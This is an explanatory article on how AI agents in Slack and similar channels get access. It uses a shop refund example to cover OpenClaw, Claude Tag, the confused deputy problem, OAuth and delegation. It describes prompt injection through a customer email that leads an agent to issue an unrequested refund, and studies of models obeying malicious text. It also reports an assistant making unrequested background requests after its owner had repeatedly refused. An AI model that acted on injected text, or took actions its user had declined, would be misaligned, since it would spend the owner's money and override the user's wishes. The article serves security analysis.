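# AI agents in messaging channels: how giving an agent access differs from configuring a chatbot

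## How a message becomes an action

An AI agent in a messaging channel is a language model that can act in other systems as well as reply to messages. People reach it where they already write to their colleagues, such as in a Slack channel, a direct message or an email inbox. The model receives a message, requests an action, gets the result back and requests another action, until the job is finished. The functions it can request are called tools, and they might run a command on a computer, query a database or send an email. A chatbot, which is simpler and older, answers in text and has no access that would let it change anything outside the conversation.

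Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, makes much the same distinction for developers. What Slack calls an "assistant" answers questions with some reasoning but cannot act on its own, while an agent receives a goal and works out the steps. Slack sorts an agent's tools into those that read (search, fetch a document), those that write (send an email, update a record), those that execute code or trigger workflows, and those that call another agent. Refunding a customer takes a write tool. Read tools can also cause harm, because an agent that can fetch a confidential document can also paste it into a channel where people who shouldn't see it will.

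Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the free and open-source agent OpenClaw in November 2025, at first under the name Warelay. People run it on their own machines, pair it with a model such as Claude or GPT, and talk to it over WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar services. OpenAI followed on 22 April 2026 with agents that a whole team can share. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as "an evolution of GPTs", the customised versions of ChatGPT that users had been able to make since 2023. A team builds the agent once and uses it in ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI's product team has one that answers employees' questions in Slack channels and can file a ticket when it finds a new problem.

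Anthropic launched Claude Tag on 23 June. In *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*, Nolan (2026) described a single Claude identity that everyone in a company shares inside Slack, with administrators setting its access channel by channel. Anthropic's Cat Wu told Nolan that Claude Tag was already approving and merging 65% of the code changes submitted by the company's product team. On 20 August, Slack announced Slack Code, which brings coding agents from several makers into shared channels. In *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*, Nuñez (2026) reported that when someone tags one of these agents, it opens a channel for the project, works there in view of the team and archives the channel at the end. Anyone in the channel can redirect the work while it is under way. In a demonstration by Jeff Wang of Cognition, which makes the coding agent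 Devin, a designer added a design file to the channel mid-task and the agent incorporated it.

### Setting up a chatbot

Suppose an online shop wants a chatbot for its support staff. Someone writes a system prompt, which is text that the software places before every conversation. The prompt sets a persona, meaning a name and a manner of speaking, and topic limits, such as answering questions about orders and deliveries but declining to give legal advice. The shop then adds reference documents such as the refund policy and the courier's delivery times. The software either includes these in full or searches them for passages relevant to the question.

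All of these settings reach the model as text, and the model outputs text. A careless setting can still do damage if the chatbot quotes last year's refund policy, or promises money the shop never meant to pay, and the customer relies on it. But somebody still has to log in to the refund system and issue the refund before any money moves.

### Ana, Ben and order 4417

A shop has a Slack channel for support. Ana, an employee, is allowed to refund up to £100. Ben is a contractor and is not allowed to issue refunds. A message appears in the channel: "refund order 4417, £80".

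A chatbot can only reply with text. Depending on its system prompt, it might explain how to issue a refund, quote the policy or draft an apology to the customer. It might even write, falsely, that the refund has gone through, but it cannot send the customer the £80. If Ana sent the message, she can still issue the refund herself, but Ben could not, because his login doesn't allow him to issue refunds.

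An agent with a refund tool looks up order 4417, finds that the customer paid at least £80, requests the refund and posts a confirmation. Because the money has now gone, it matters a good deal whether Ana or Ben wrote the message, but the words are the same in either case.

The requester is the person whose message sets the agent to work, here Ana or Ben. A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the agent ought to follow. The shop is a principal because it set up the agent. Ana is presumably one too, at least for refunds up to £100. Ben may be a principal when he asks where a parcel is but not when he asks for a refund, so a requester can lack authority over what he requests.

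### Getting past the gate

OpenClaw is a good example to trace because its documentation describes a message's path in unusual detail. Commercial products differ in the specifics.

OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes one long-running program, the gateway, that holds every connection to Slack, WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Signal, iMessage and a web chat. Each service has its own format, so each needs a channel adapter, which is code that converts incoming events into a standard form. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, call this the access layer and describe three more behind it. A routing layer matches the message to an agent and a conversation, a business layer runs the model and the tools, and a storage layer keeps the settings, conversations and logs.

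To connect Slack, the operator (whoever runs the installation) gives the gateway two secrets, which Slack's setup guide calls a bot token and a signing secret. The bot token lets the gateway act in Slack as the bot, and the signing secret lets it check that an incoming event came from Slack. The bot token is a credential, meaning a key or token that a system accepts as proof of permission. It works only on Slack, so the shop's refund system would reject it.

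Next the gateway checks whether this sender may start the agent. OpenClaw's *Groups* lists the checks for a shared channel in order: the general group policy, the allowlist, and whether the message mentions the agent. Under the default settings, a message can start the agent only if the operator has put the group or the sender on the allowlist and the message mentions the agent. The gateway keeps a message that lacks only the mention as context for later. So if Ben writes his refund line in an admitted channel and forgets to tag the agent, the agent doesn't start, but his message may be in the model's context ten minutes later when Ana tags the agent about something else.

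Direct messages go through a different check. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* explains that by default an unknown sender receives a pairing code, and the agent ignores the sender until the operator approves the request. The code expires after an hour.

These checks decide who may start the agent, but they have no built-in refund limits. If the operator has admitted everyone in the support channel, Ana and Ben both get through. The operator can also write tool rules for a specific channel or sender, which could allow Ana to use the refund tool and deny it to Ben. OpenClaw applies those rules based on the current requester, even when the prompt includes other people's words. It recommends tying the rules to fixed account identifiers, since Ben could change his display name to "Ana". Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date. Without them, an admitted sender can use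 any tool the agent has. OpenClaw accepts a company-wide agent only where all its users are inside one trust boundary, the line around people and machines that hold the same powers.

### What the model gets to see

The model retains no information between requests, so each time the software has to gather everything relevant and send it to the model as the context. The programming-education site freeCodeCamp calls assembling the context "the most consequential engineering decision" in such a system.

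In OpenClaw, the context starts with the project's base instructions and skills, which are written guides to particular tasks. The installation's own files come next, including AGENTS.md and SOUL.md, which contain standing instructions and a persona, and MEMORY.md, which contains notes from earlier work. A chatbot's entire configuration thus makes up one part of the agent's context. Recent messages from the channel follow, and the new request comes last. By default, each channel has a single session, a continuing conversation with its own history, so Ana and Ben are adding to the same one.

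Mixing sources exposes the agent to prompt injection, which is text that someone has written into material the agent reads so that the model will take it as an instruction. Suppose the thread about order 4417 includes an email in which the customer tells the support assistant to refund order 4418 as well. The customer didn't have to pass the sender check, because it covers only the person who starts the agent. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists channel messages, web pages, documents and emails among the possible sources of prompt injection.

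OpenClaw lets the operator filter part of this material. By default, it keeps quoted messages and thread history from everyone, including people who are not on the allowlist. A stricter setting removes what those people wrote. The filter covers only the surrounding text that the channel supplies, not web pages or files that the agent fetches while working.

### The call and the credential

Once the context is assembled, the software sends it to the model. The model returns either a plain text reply or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. The model cannot carry out the call itself. The surrounding software, called the runtime, extracts the call from the model's output, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back to the model. For order 4417, the first call probably fetches the order. The second calls the refund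 tool with an amount of £80.

Before a tool runs, the runtime checks the inputs against the tool's schema, a formal description of which inputs it takes and in what form. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes this check in some detail, including how an identifier such as "00123" is kept as text so that it does not lose its zeros. The check can catch a refund request with no amount, but it does not test whether Ben may issue refunds, and a well-formed call from him looks just like one from Ana. The same page describes a point just before the tool runs where a plugin can inspect and block the call, and an operator can put a firm rule about refunds there. Jin and colleagues regard the tool layer as a major amplifier of risk, because a tool can turn a slip in the model's reasoning or an injected instruction into a real action.

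The refund tool also needs a credential to show that it has permission to use the refund system. Typically the tool's own code attaches this credential, so the model never has to see it. The setup now involves three credentials, which people often confuse. Two of them are the bot token for Slack and the key for the model provider, which OpenClaw looks up at the start of a run. The refund system accepts neither of these and requires its own credential, whose limits determine what the tool can do with the shop's money.

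The credential could be Ana's, since she might have signed in to the refund system through the agent earlier and left it with a token that carries her £100 limit. It could also belong to a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. OpenClaw's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* gives an example in its April 2026 instructions for letting new Gmail messages wake the agent. The operator gives a Google service account a single role, which lets it publish notices to one named message queue. The systems, data and actions that a grant of access covers are its scope, and the scope here is very narrow. A refund credential could also be narrow, allowing the agent only to read orders and refund up to £100. But if someone set it up hastily, it could give the agent access to the shop's entire payment account.

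When the request arrives, the refund system checks the credential and its scope. An £80 refund goes through with Ana's credential because it is within the limit, but the system rejects it with Ben's. With a service account that can refund up to £100, the refund goes through whether Ana or Ben wrote the message, because the system can check only the account. The software could also pass along the requester's name, but something at the receiving end would then have to check it against a list of who may do what.

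When the refund system returns a success message, the runtime adds it to the context, the model writes a confirmation, and the gateway posts it in the channel. Some jobs take longer, and by default OpenClaw allows a single attempt by the model to run for up to 48 hours. It handles one run at a time in each session. A message that arrives during a run either waits or is added to that run, depending on a setting. In a shared channel, that message may well come from someone other than the person who made the first request.

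OpenClaw saves the conversation as a transcript. The gateway keeps a separate audit log of which account did what and when. This log contains only metadata: where a run came from, which steps started and ended, and what result codes they returned. It leaves out the messages and the inputs to tools. A manager looking into the £80 refund could see from the log that a tool had run and succeeded, but would have to open the transcript to find the order number and the sentence that prompted the refund. The refund system also keeps its own records, under the name of the account the agent used.

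### Runs that start without a message

An agent can also act without receiving a message. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the scheduler runs in the gateway, outside the model. The gateway stores each job in a database so that a restart does not lose it. At the scheduled time, the gateway starts a run with the saved instructions and posts the result to a chat. In the sample job from the April 2026 instructions, the agent summarises overnight updates at 7 a.m. Los Angeles time every day, and the summary goes to a Slack channel.

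According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the first setup creates a job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes and reports to the owner by direct message. The owner can edit the job or delete it for good, but until then it can run up to 48 times a day without anyone asking for each run. OpenClaw also has the model offer to schedule a task when someone has asked for much the same thing several times. If the person agrees, the agent creates the job and runs it once straight away, so the person sees real output before the first scheduled run.

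Other makers offer the same mechanism. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, saves the user's prompt and runs it at whatever interval the user chooses, with the same connected tools as an ordinary task. OpenAI lets a ChatGPT task start when a new email arrives in Gmail, a new post appears in a Slack channel, or there is activity on a proposed code change in GitHub. An event trigger falls somewhere between a schedule and a request, since a customer who writes to the shop's inbox may start an agent without knowing it exists.

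A scheduled run needs authority, but no requester is present to supply it. In OpenClaw, the run uses the job's own scheduled authority and does not inherit the state of the conversation in which someone created the job. Suppose Ana tells the agent that every weekday at nine it should refund any order under £100 that the courier has marked as lost. When the job runs, the agent works from her stored instruction and whatever the courier's notes contain. If one of those notes contains an injected instruction, Ana probably won't be there to notice. If she later moves to another team, the refunds will continue until somebody changes the job or revokes the authority behind it.

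## Is delegated access different in kind from chatbot settings?

The refunds that Ana scheduled would continue after she changed teams, which no chatbot setting could cause. Several security researchers conclude that giving an agent access is different in kind from configuring a chatbot. Others see an agent as a familiar program with an account, except that people can now instruct it in ordinary English. The disagreement affects who at the shop should set up the agent. Whoever writes the prompt can do it if an agent is a chatbot with more settings, but if it holds authority, the person who hands out logins to the refund system should be involved.

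### What changes when the shop adds the refund tool

Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells Ana that order 4417 qualifies for a refund. She can check the policy, see the mistake and not issue the refund. If an agent makes the same mistake, it has already sent the £80 by the time she reads the confirmation. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, takes the moment of the tool call as its unit of analysis. Until that moment the shop has only text, and a check can still stop the refund. The difference is smaller when an action is easy to reverse. Anyone can undo a wrong label on a support ticket in seconds, and the shop might even recover the £80 by asking for it.

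Prompts and credentials also have different functions. Anthropic's *Set organization instructions* lists what a company might include in its standing instructions for Claude: communication standards, formatting requirements, compliance guidance and background on its field. These all affect how Claude replies. For Claude Tag, Anthropic distinguishes connectors (links to outside services) and plugins, which determine what Claude can do, from instructions and memory, which shape how Claude does it. Anthropic also warns administrators that custom instructions are "guidance, not an enforced guardrail", and advises them to use access controls to block an action.

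If the shop's prompt includes the sentence "Do not issue refunds for contractors", the model may well follow it. But the refund system never receives that sentence, and it accepts the same calls from the agent's account with or without it. If the shop revokes the credential instead, the agent cannot issue a refund, whatever is written in the prompt or the channel. In Claude Tag, anyone in a channel who also belongs to the company's Claude organisation can by default edit that channel's instructions, but ordinary members cannot change its credentials. If Ben belongs to the organisation, he could delete the sentence about contractors.

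People can talk a chatbot into writing foolish things, but they are usually the ones who read them. Talking an agent into something can let people do things they don't have permission to do themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and can write to files across a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't in the IT group that has those privileges.

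The channel determines how many people in the shop could do the same. According to Anthropic's *Work with Claude Tag*, anyone in a Slack channel can tag Claude and give it work, though Anthropic also lets administrators restrict this to members of the organisation or, on one plan, to certain roles. Everyone who joins a public channel gets the access attached to it, so Anthropic cautions that the channel's join policy effectively becomes the access control. If the support channel is public and the shop has set no restriction, a warehouse temp can ask for refunds as soon as they join.

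The wording of a request therefore cannot settle whether it is legitimate. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, build this into a definition. They judge an action against its context: the user's request, the steps so far, the agent's memory, the state of outside systems, the sources that have proved their identity, and a map of who may access what. An action is secure only if it passes four tests:

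- The agent is pursuing an objective that the user authorised.
- The particular action serves that objective.
- The instruction came from an authenticated source.
- The flow of information respects the map of permissions.

Ben's refund request can pass the identity check because he has logged in to Slack as himself, but it fails the permissions check because the map doesn't link him to refunds. The same message from Ana passes both checks.

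An agent can also act when nobody is around. A chatbot does nothing until somebody writes to it, whereas Ana's refund job runs every weekday at nine. In Claude Tag, a checking model normally reviews each action before Claude takes it and can stop it. Administrators can also approve an action in advance by writing an "allow rule" in plain language, and Claude then carries out that action without anyone approving it at the time. For example, the shop might write that refunding parcels the courier has lost is normal work in this channel. If a rule like this goes out of date, the agent keeps paying out every weekday until someone notices, whereas a chatbot with an out-of-date refund policy misleads only the people who ask.

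### The compiler and the billing file

Ben's refund is an example of a failure known since the 1980s as the confused deputy. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) told a story he called nearly true, from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Anyone using the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had also adapted the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in a file in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

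The company's billing information was in SYSX too, in a file named BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the licence. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's authority because he ran it, and it had the licence from Tymshare. It should have used the licence for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate powers and can be led to use them by someone who lacks them. An agent that holds a service account for refunds closely fits this description.

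| At Tymshare | In the shop's channel |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The agent |
| The user, who supplies the file name BILL | Ben, who writes "refund order 4417, £80" |
| The user's own authority, which does not extend to BILL | Ben's own authority, which does not extend to refunds |
| The licence, which Tymshare granted for the statistics file | The service account, which the shop set up for refunds that authorised staff request |
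| The operating system, which checks the compiler's licence | The refund system, which checks the service account |
| The lost billing information | The £80 |

In both cases the final check works as designed but gives the wrong result, and the records look normal. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar scenario with a purchasing agent, where the audit logs appear legitimate because a trusted account performed the action, which delays detection.

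Hardy insisted that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare added the licence. The same thing can happen to a prompt. "Help anyone in this channel with refunds" is a sensible instruction for a chatbot that explains the policy. Once someone connects the refund tool, the same words can lead the agent to pay Ben's refunds. Perhaps the best argument that access is more than another setting is that adding it changes what the existing settings do.

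The obvious fixes at Tymshare did not work well. The compiler could not reject all file names in SYSX, since some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Banning the name BILL would not have protected the other sensitive files. The rules for opening a file grew until they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Tymshare then added a command that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. This would have protected BILL, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities.

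Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for his output file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics. In the shop, Ana would give the agent a capability that only allowed it to refund order 4417, and Ben would have no capability to give.

### Running deployments from a chat room

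Much of this is familiar to experienced systems administrators. The code-hosting company GitHub has long had a chat bot named Hubot, and GitHub (2012) described "Tell Hubot to deploy it" as a normal step in releasing a change to its website. In a talk, Newland (2013) described a growing library of Hubot commands that any GitHub employee could run in several chat rooms. Two years later, GitHub (2015) reported that it made all its deployments this way, several hundred a week. Staff also used chat commands to change internet address records and install software on particular servers. GitHub (2021) still deployed its website mainly from chat, by then in a Slack room called #dotcom-ops.

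People call this practice ChatOps. A mistaken command took effect, just as a mistaken refund does, and GitHub managed the danger with ordinary controls. Hubot would not deploy code that had failed its automated tests, or accept a deployment command from the wrong room. After a deployment, it blocked other developers from deploying to the website until the first had finished. If the new code was faulty, engineers rolled it back.

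People also worried about who might be in a chat room before language models existed. In 2018, TechBeacon, a publication for IT staff, warned that anyone who could get into a chat room might be able to issue commands to a company's infrastructure. Anthropic now gives a very similar caution about public channels. TechBeacon recommended passing the identity of the person typing to the system that carries out the command, and checking permission there. PoshBot's *Command Authorization* describes how that bot also ties individual commands to permissions, roles and groups. If Ana has a role that includes the refund command and Ben does not, the problem of order 4417 does not arise.

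Service accounts and overnight jobs are older still. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and want organisations to manage them within existing security frameworks. Surapani and colleagues think agents strain access control, but concede that none of the individual principles they rely on is new.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models and the philosophy of language, treats so-called agentic AI as human agency that people have delegated to a computer. On this account, the kind of agency that matters for blame depends on accountability and commitment, so responsibility stays with people. When an agent seems to escape control, the delay between its actions and human oversight has grown, which the paper concludes "raises the stakes of delegation without altering its structure". Zhang and Xu (2026) reach a compatible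 position from economics in *Delegation Rights*. They argue that an agent working inside someone's account has no entitlement of its own there. Its authority comes from the account holder, who can revoke it, and cannot exceed what the holder may already do. The new question is whether the holder may exercise those rights through a machine.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) scores a chatbot and a chat assistant with tools on the same list of elements. The two differ in only one element, but that element is enough to class the assistant as a delegated agent. A small difference on the scale can therefore put two systems in different classes.

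These arguments make a persuasive case that responsibility does not pass to an agent merely because it can act. They are less helpful on whether text in a prompt can replace a limit on a credential. The agencies place agents within ordinary IT security, but they also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and warn that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always carry over to agents.

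### Fixed commands and open-ended language

Hubot was safe partly because it could not interpret ordinary requests. GitHub's *Say Hello to Hubot* describes a bot that sits in chat rooms and waits for specific strings of text. Hubot's *Implementation* explains that the software compares each new message with a list of patterns and, when one matches, runs the function a programmer attached to it. "/deploy github/my-feature to production" matches the deployment command, but a plausible email asking someone to get the new feature live today would not, unless it contained the command. GitHub's staff could work out what each command would do by reading the scripts.

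An agent has a finite set of tools but no list of phrases that trigger them. The model chooses which tools to call, in what order and with what inputs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) identifies this as a security problem in its own right, because the sequence of calls depends on context that includes retrieved documents, tool results and other unvetted text.

Passing along the requester's identity, as ChatOps does, then solves only part of the problem. Suppose Ana writes "sort out the thread about 4417". The thread still contains the customer's email, which also asks for a refund on order 4418, and the model issues both refunds. The refund system receives Ana's name and an amount within her limit, so it approves a payment she never asked for. The customer only had to send an email, whereas Hardy's user had to run the compiler himself. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes this as the classic confused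 deputy, reached through the material that the agent has to read.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can fix SQL injection by sending the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats them as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything in its input. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike the classical confused deputy, which designers can fix. Training can lower the risk but not remove it, and in the Agents of Chaos experiments, researchers got agents to comply with people who were not their owners.

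Models vary enormously in how easily they are confused. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports on 27 models given malicious text that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The trials ran in a sandbox, so they do not measure successful attacks on real companies. A score of zero is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks in that test.

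Mellafe Zuvic also distinguishes having a refund tool from having authority to issue a refund of a particular amount to a particular account. The audit covered the agent-building toolkits LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and the agent toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools the model gets, but by default none of them checks the values in each call against what the operator allows. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's normal path carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

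A small program that checked the account against the operator's allowlist stopped the identical call. This supports the sceptics, because the remedy was an ordinary allowlist with no AI in it. The program would not have stopped the refund on order 4418 if the customer, account and amount were all on the allowlist.

### Where the line falls

A chatbot that only talks can still cost its operator money. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for what its website chatbot had told a passenger about bereavement fares. If the shop's chatbot wrongly promises a customer £80, the shop may end up paying, but it has a chance to catch the error or dispute the claim first. An agent with a refund tool can pay the £80 before the shop can do either. The financial difference between a wrong answer and a wrong act is therefore one of degree and depends on how quickly the act takes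 effect and how hard it is to reverse.

Acting unattended is also a difference of degree. Scheduled scripts have moved money at night for decades, though a script repeats the same steps and an agent chooses its steps each time. Exposure to other people's messages is a difference of degree too. An employee in GitHub's chat room could already use the bot's powers. With an agent, the group expands from people who can type a command to anyone whose writing the model reads.

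Giving an agent access differs in kind from instructing it. A prompt cannot add or remove a permission in the refund system, so a shop that writes "never refund for contractors" has not set a limit that the system enforces. Combining real authority with free-form input is also new. Hubot had real authority but accepted only fixed commands, while a chatbot accepts any wording but has no authority to misuse. An agent in a channel accepts any wording and has real authority, so the shop loses both protections.

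Read-only access is hard to classify. A chatbot given the refund policy and one that can search every staff file both use stored text to write replies, and neither can change a record. But the second could reveal Ana's salary to Ben, depending on whose permissions the search uses. The shop cannot choose those permissions through the prompt.

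## Letting the agent act with the permissions of the person who asks

If the search runs with Ben's permissions, it cannot show him Ana's salary, because he cannot open the staff files himself. Act-as-user access applies the same limit to everything the agent does. The agent has no permissions of its own and works through the requester's accounts, so it may do anything the requester may do and nothing else.

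Ana has permission to issue refunds of up to £100 and Ben has permission to issue none, so the agent can make the £80 refund on order 4417 when Ana asks but not when Ben does. A £150 refund fails for Ana whether she enters it in the refund system or asks the agent in Slack, so she can't use the agent to exceed her limit.

The main advantage is that people can't use the agent to do anything they don't have permission to do themselves. If Hardy's compiler had run with only the user's authority, it could not have opened Tymshare's billing file, and nobody would have had to write rules about file names.

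The shop also doesn't need to write a new policy, because its refund system already enforces rules about who may issue refunds. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* for reusing such rules, because an agent can trigger too many kinds of action for anyone to list all the permitted ones. Their example is an employee's assistant that inherits the employee's rights to documents.

Finally, every action can be traced to a person. A manager who finds the £80 refund under Ana's name knows to ask her about it, but would not know whom to ask if it were under a shared service account.

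The rule can also block useful actions. If Tymshare's compiler had run with only the user's authority, it could not have written its statistics, because users had no rights over that file. Similarly, a shop that wants Ben to send a £5 apology voucher through the agent must first give Ben himself permission to send vouchers.

### What Ana agrees to when she clicks Allow

Most products implement the rule with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without giving it the password. The first time Ana asks for a refund, the agent's software sends her browser to the refund system's sign-in page. She logs in and sees a consent screen that names the program and lists the permissions it requests, such as "view orders" and "issue refunds". Each of these permissions is a scope in OAuth's narrower sense of the word.

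When Ana clicks Allow, the refund system sends the agent's software a short-lived code, which the software exchanges for an access token. The refund tool attaches this token to its calls. Access tokens usually expire within hours, so the software often also gets a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens while Ana is away.

A scope cannot give Ana's agent any permission that Ana lacks. As Ibrahim and Li point out, scopes record what the user has approved, but the system that holds the resource still decides whether to allow each action. If S is the set of actions that the approved scopes cover, the agent can perform only actions in both P(u) and S. Ben could click Allow on the same screen and get a token with the "issue refunds" scope, but the refund system would still reject his £80 refund because his account lacks that permission.

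Ibrahim and Li doubt that OAuth suits agents well. A token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, but an agent may come up with actions that nobody foresaw when writing the list of scopes. OAuth also works poorly when agents pass work to other agents. If a developer's coding agent hands a job to a ticketing agent, the developer's authority has to be passed on through several nested tokens.

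### One name or two

The support agent can pass Ana's identity to the refund system in two ways, which RFC 8693 distinguishes. This internet standard, issued by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2020, describes how a program can trade one token for another. The agent might send Ana's token to an authorisation server, the machine that issues tokens, and ask for one that works on refunds. It can also include a second token that identifies the agent itself.

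Under impersonation, the new token names only Ana, so the refund system cannot distinguish the agent from her, and its log shows the refund as if she had issued it herself. Under delegation, the token names Ana as its subject and the agent in a separate field called "act", short for actor. If the support agent passes the job to a payments agent, that field can name both agents, but the standard allows only Ana and the payments agent, as the current actor, to affect the access decision.

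Ana's permissions can set the upper limit in both cases. But with delegation, the shop can treat Ana and her agent differently, for example by allowing her £100 by hand and £30 through the agent. It can also see from the log which refunds she issued herself. Ibrahim and Li favour delegation. They want agents to have a separate identity from the user's and to act only when a user has delegated authority to them.

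An agent can also impersonate a person more crudely, by logging in with their password instead of using a token. CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, reported that banks had detected personal agents operating in customers' accounts. US banks have begun to block outside agents, including those that customers had given their login details, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026). The banks are also exploring controlled access.

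### Products that use the asker's account

The data-catalogue company Alation has built a Slack assistant that follows the rule closely. According to Alation's *Security and permissions*, the assistant acts as the person asking, not as a shared bot account. Each person signs in through OAuth, and the app stores the link between their Slack user ID and their Alation identity. The app then sends every question to Alation under the asker's token, so two colleagues with different roles can ask the same question and get different results.

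Salesforce's Employee Agents identify whoever invokes them and follow that person's permissions, while its Service Agents run as a dedicated user, whoever is asking. Salesforce wants companies to use Employee Agents in Slack. A company that already has a Service Agent for the job has to build an Employee Agent alongside it, because the two identity models are not interchangeable.

Anthropic's *How agent identity works* explains that Claude Tag uses service accounts in a channel, but in a direct message it runs on the individual's own claude.ai account, with that person's connectors. The work counts against that person's paid seat and carries their name. If Ana asks for a code change in a direct message, GitHub lists her as the author of the pull request (a proposed code change). A colleague who reads only the author line would see Ana's name and no sign of the agent, much as under impersonation.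 Claude Code in Slack, which hands coding requests to Anthropic's coding agent, also works under the requester's account.

OpenAI lets the builder of a workspace agent choose whose account the agent uses for each connected app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists two options: "End-user account", where each person who runs the agent signs in with their own account, and "Agent-owned account", where everyone uses one shared connection. The "End-user account" option is not available in Slack, because OpenAI requires every app connection there to be shared.

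Because of that requirement, the agent can end up acting with the permissions of the person who connected it instead of those of the person who asks. OpenAI recommends a service account for the shared connection, but a builder can use a personal account, and OpenAI warns that other people may then trigger actions through it. Suppose Ana builds the shop's agent, connects it to the refund system with her own login and adds it to the support channel. Everyone in the channel can now use Ana's permissions, P(Ana), through the agent. Ben can refund up to £100, and the records will show that Ana did it.

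### When Ben joins the thread

Alation's assistant shows that an agent in Slack can use each asker's own account. This works best when only the asker gets the answer, but channels are meant for several people working together. Tenable, a security company, observes that in shared channels no single user's credentials determine what Claude Tag can reach.

Suppose Ana tags the agent and asks it to refund the damaged parcels listed in a thread. While it is working, Ben adds, "4421 was smashed too." The shop could choose among several sets of permissions for the agent to use.

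| Permissions the agent uses | What happens after Ben's message |
|---|---|
| Those of Ana, who started the task | The agent refunds 4421, and Ben has obtained a refund he may not issue |
| Those of whoever wrote last | The refund on 4421 fails, and so do the rest of Ana's refunds until she writes again |
| Only what Ana and Ben may both do | The agent can issue no refunds while Ben is taking part |

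Using Ana's permissions brings back the confused deputy problem, with Ana's account in place of the service account. OpenClaw's tool rules instead use the latest speaker's permissions. This looks safer, but if Ana then writes "carry on", her permissions return while Ben's sentence is still in the context, and the model may act on it.

Only the last option, the intersection of P(Ana) and P(Ben), reliably prevents Ben from gaining anything, but it makes the agent less useful with each person who joins. In a channel of forty people that includes a warehouse temp, the agent could do no more for Ana than for the temp, so she would be better off opening the refund system herself.

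Reading raises a similar problem, because everyone in the channel sees the answer. Slack promises that its own assistant, Slackbot, shows only what the asker can access, and it also invites people to tag Slackbot in a channel and share the answer with the team. If Ana can open a supplier's contract and Ben can't, Ben can still read a summary of it when the agent uses Ana's permissions and posts the answer in the channel.

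Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about how Claude Tag handles this. *How agent identity works* rules out personal connectors in shared channels. *Personal connectors in channels*, apparently the later of the two, allows Claude to use them there for the asker's own tasks. The asker approves the use of a connector, and in some cases Claude asks them to review a result before posting it. The review lets a person decide who may see the answer, which P(Ana) doesn't settle because it covers only what Ana may read.

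### After Ana logs off

Ana's scheduled job refunds lost parcels every weekday at nine, so it needs her permissions even when she is on holiday. The software uses a refresh token to get a new access token each morning, and the refund system checks that token against Ana's account as usual.

When Ana moves to another team, the shop should remove her right to issue refunds. If it does, the job fails the next morning, as the rule requires. But the shop still owes the customers their money, and it may not learn that the job failed until they complain. If the shop forgets to remove her right, the refunds continue under her name. Either way, work that belongs to the shop depends on one employee's account.

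Some products at least check whether anyone still wants the work. According to Cursor's manual *Work with Grok Bot*, xAI's assistant Grok Bot may ask a user who has been away for a long time whether to keep scheduled routines running, and may pause them if the user doesn't answer.

Grok Bot also shows how an agent can stay within P(u) and still do something u has refused. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes research by NewCore, which sells controls for AI agents. Over five days, two Bots on employees' accounts made 31 requests to calendars, email, Slack, GitHub and Notion while nobody was talking to them. None of the requests appeared in the chat history. One owner had turned down the offer of a morning check-in four times.

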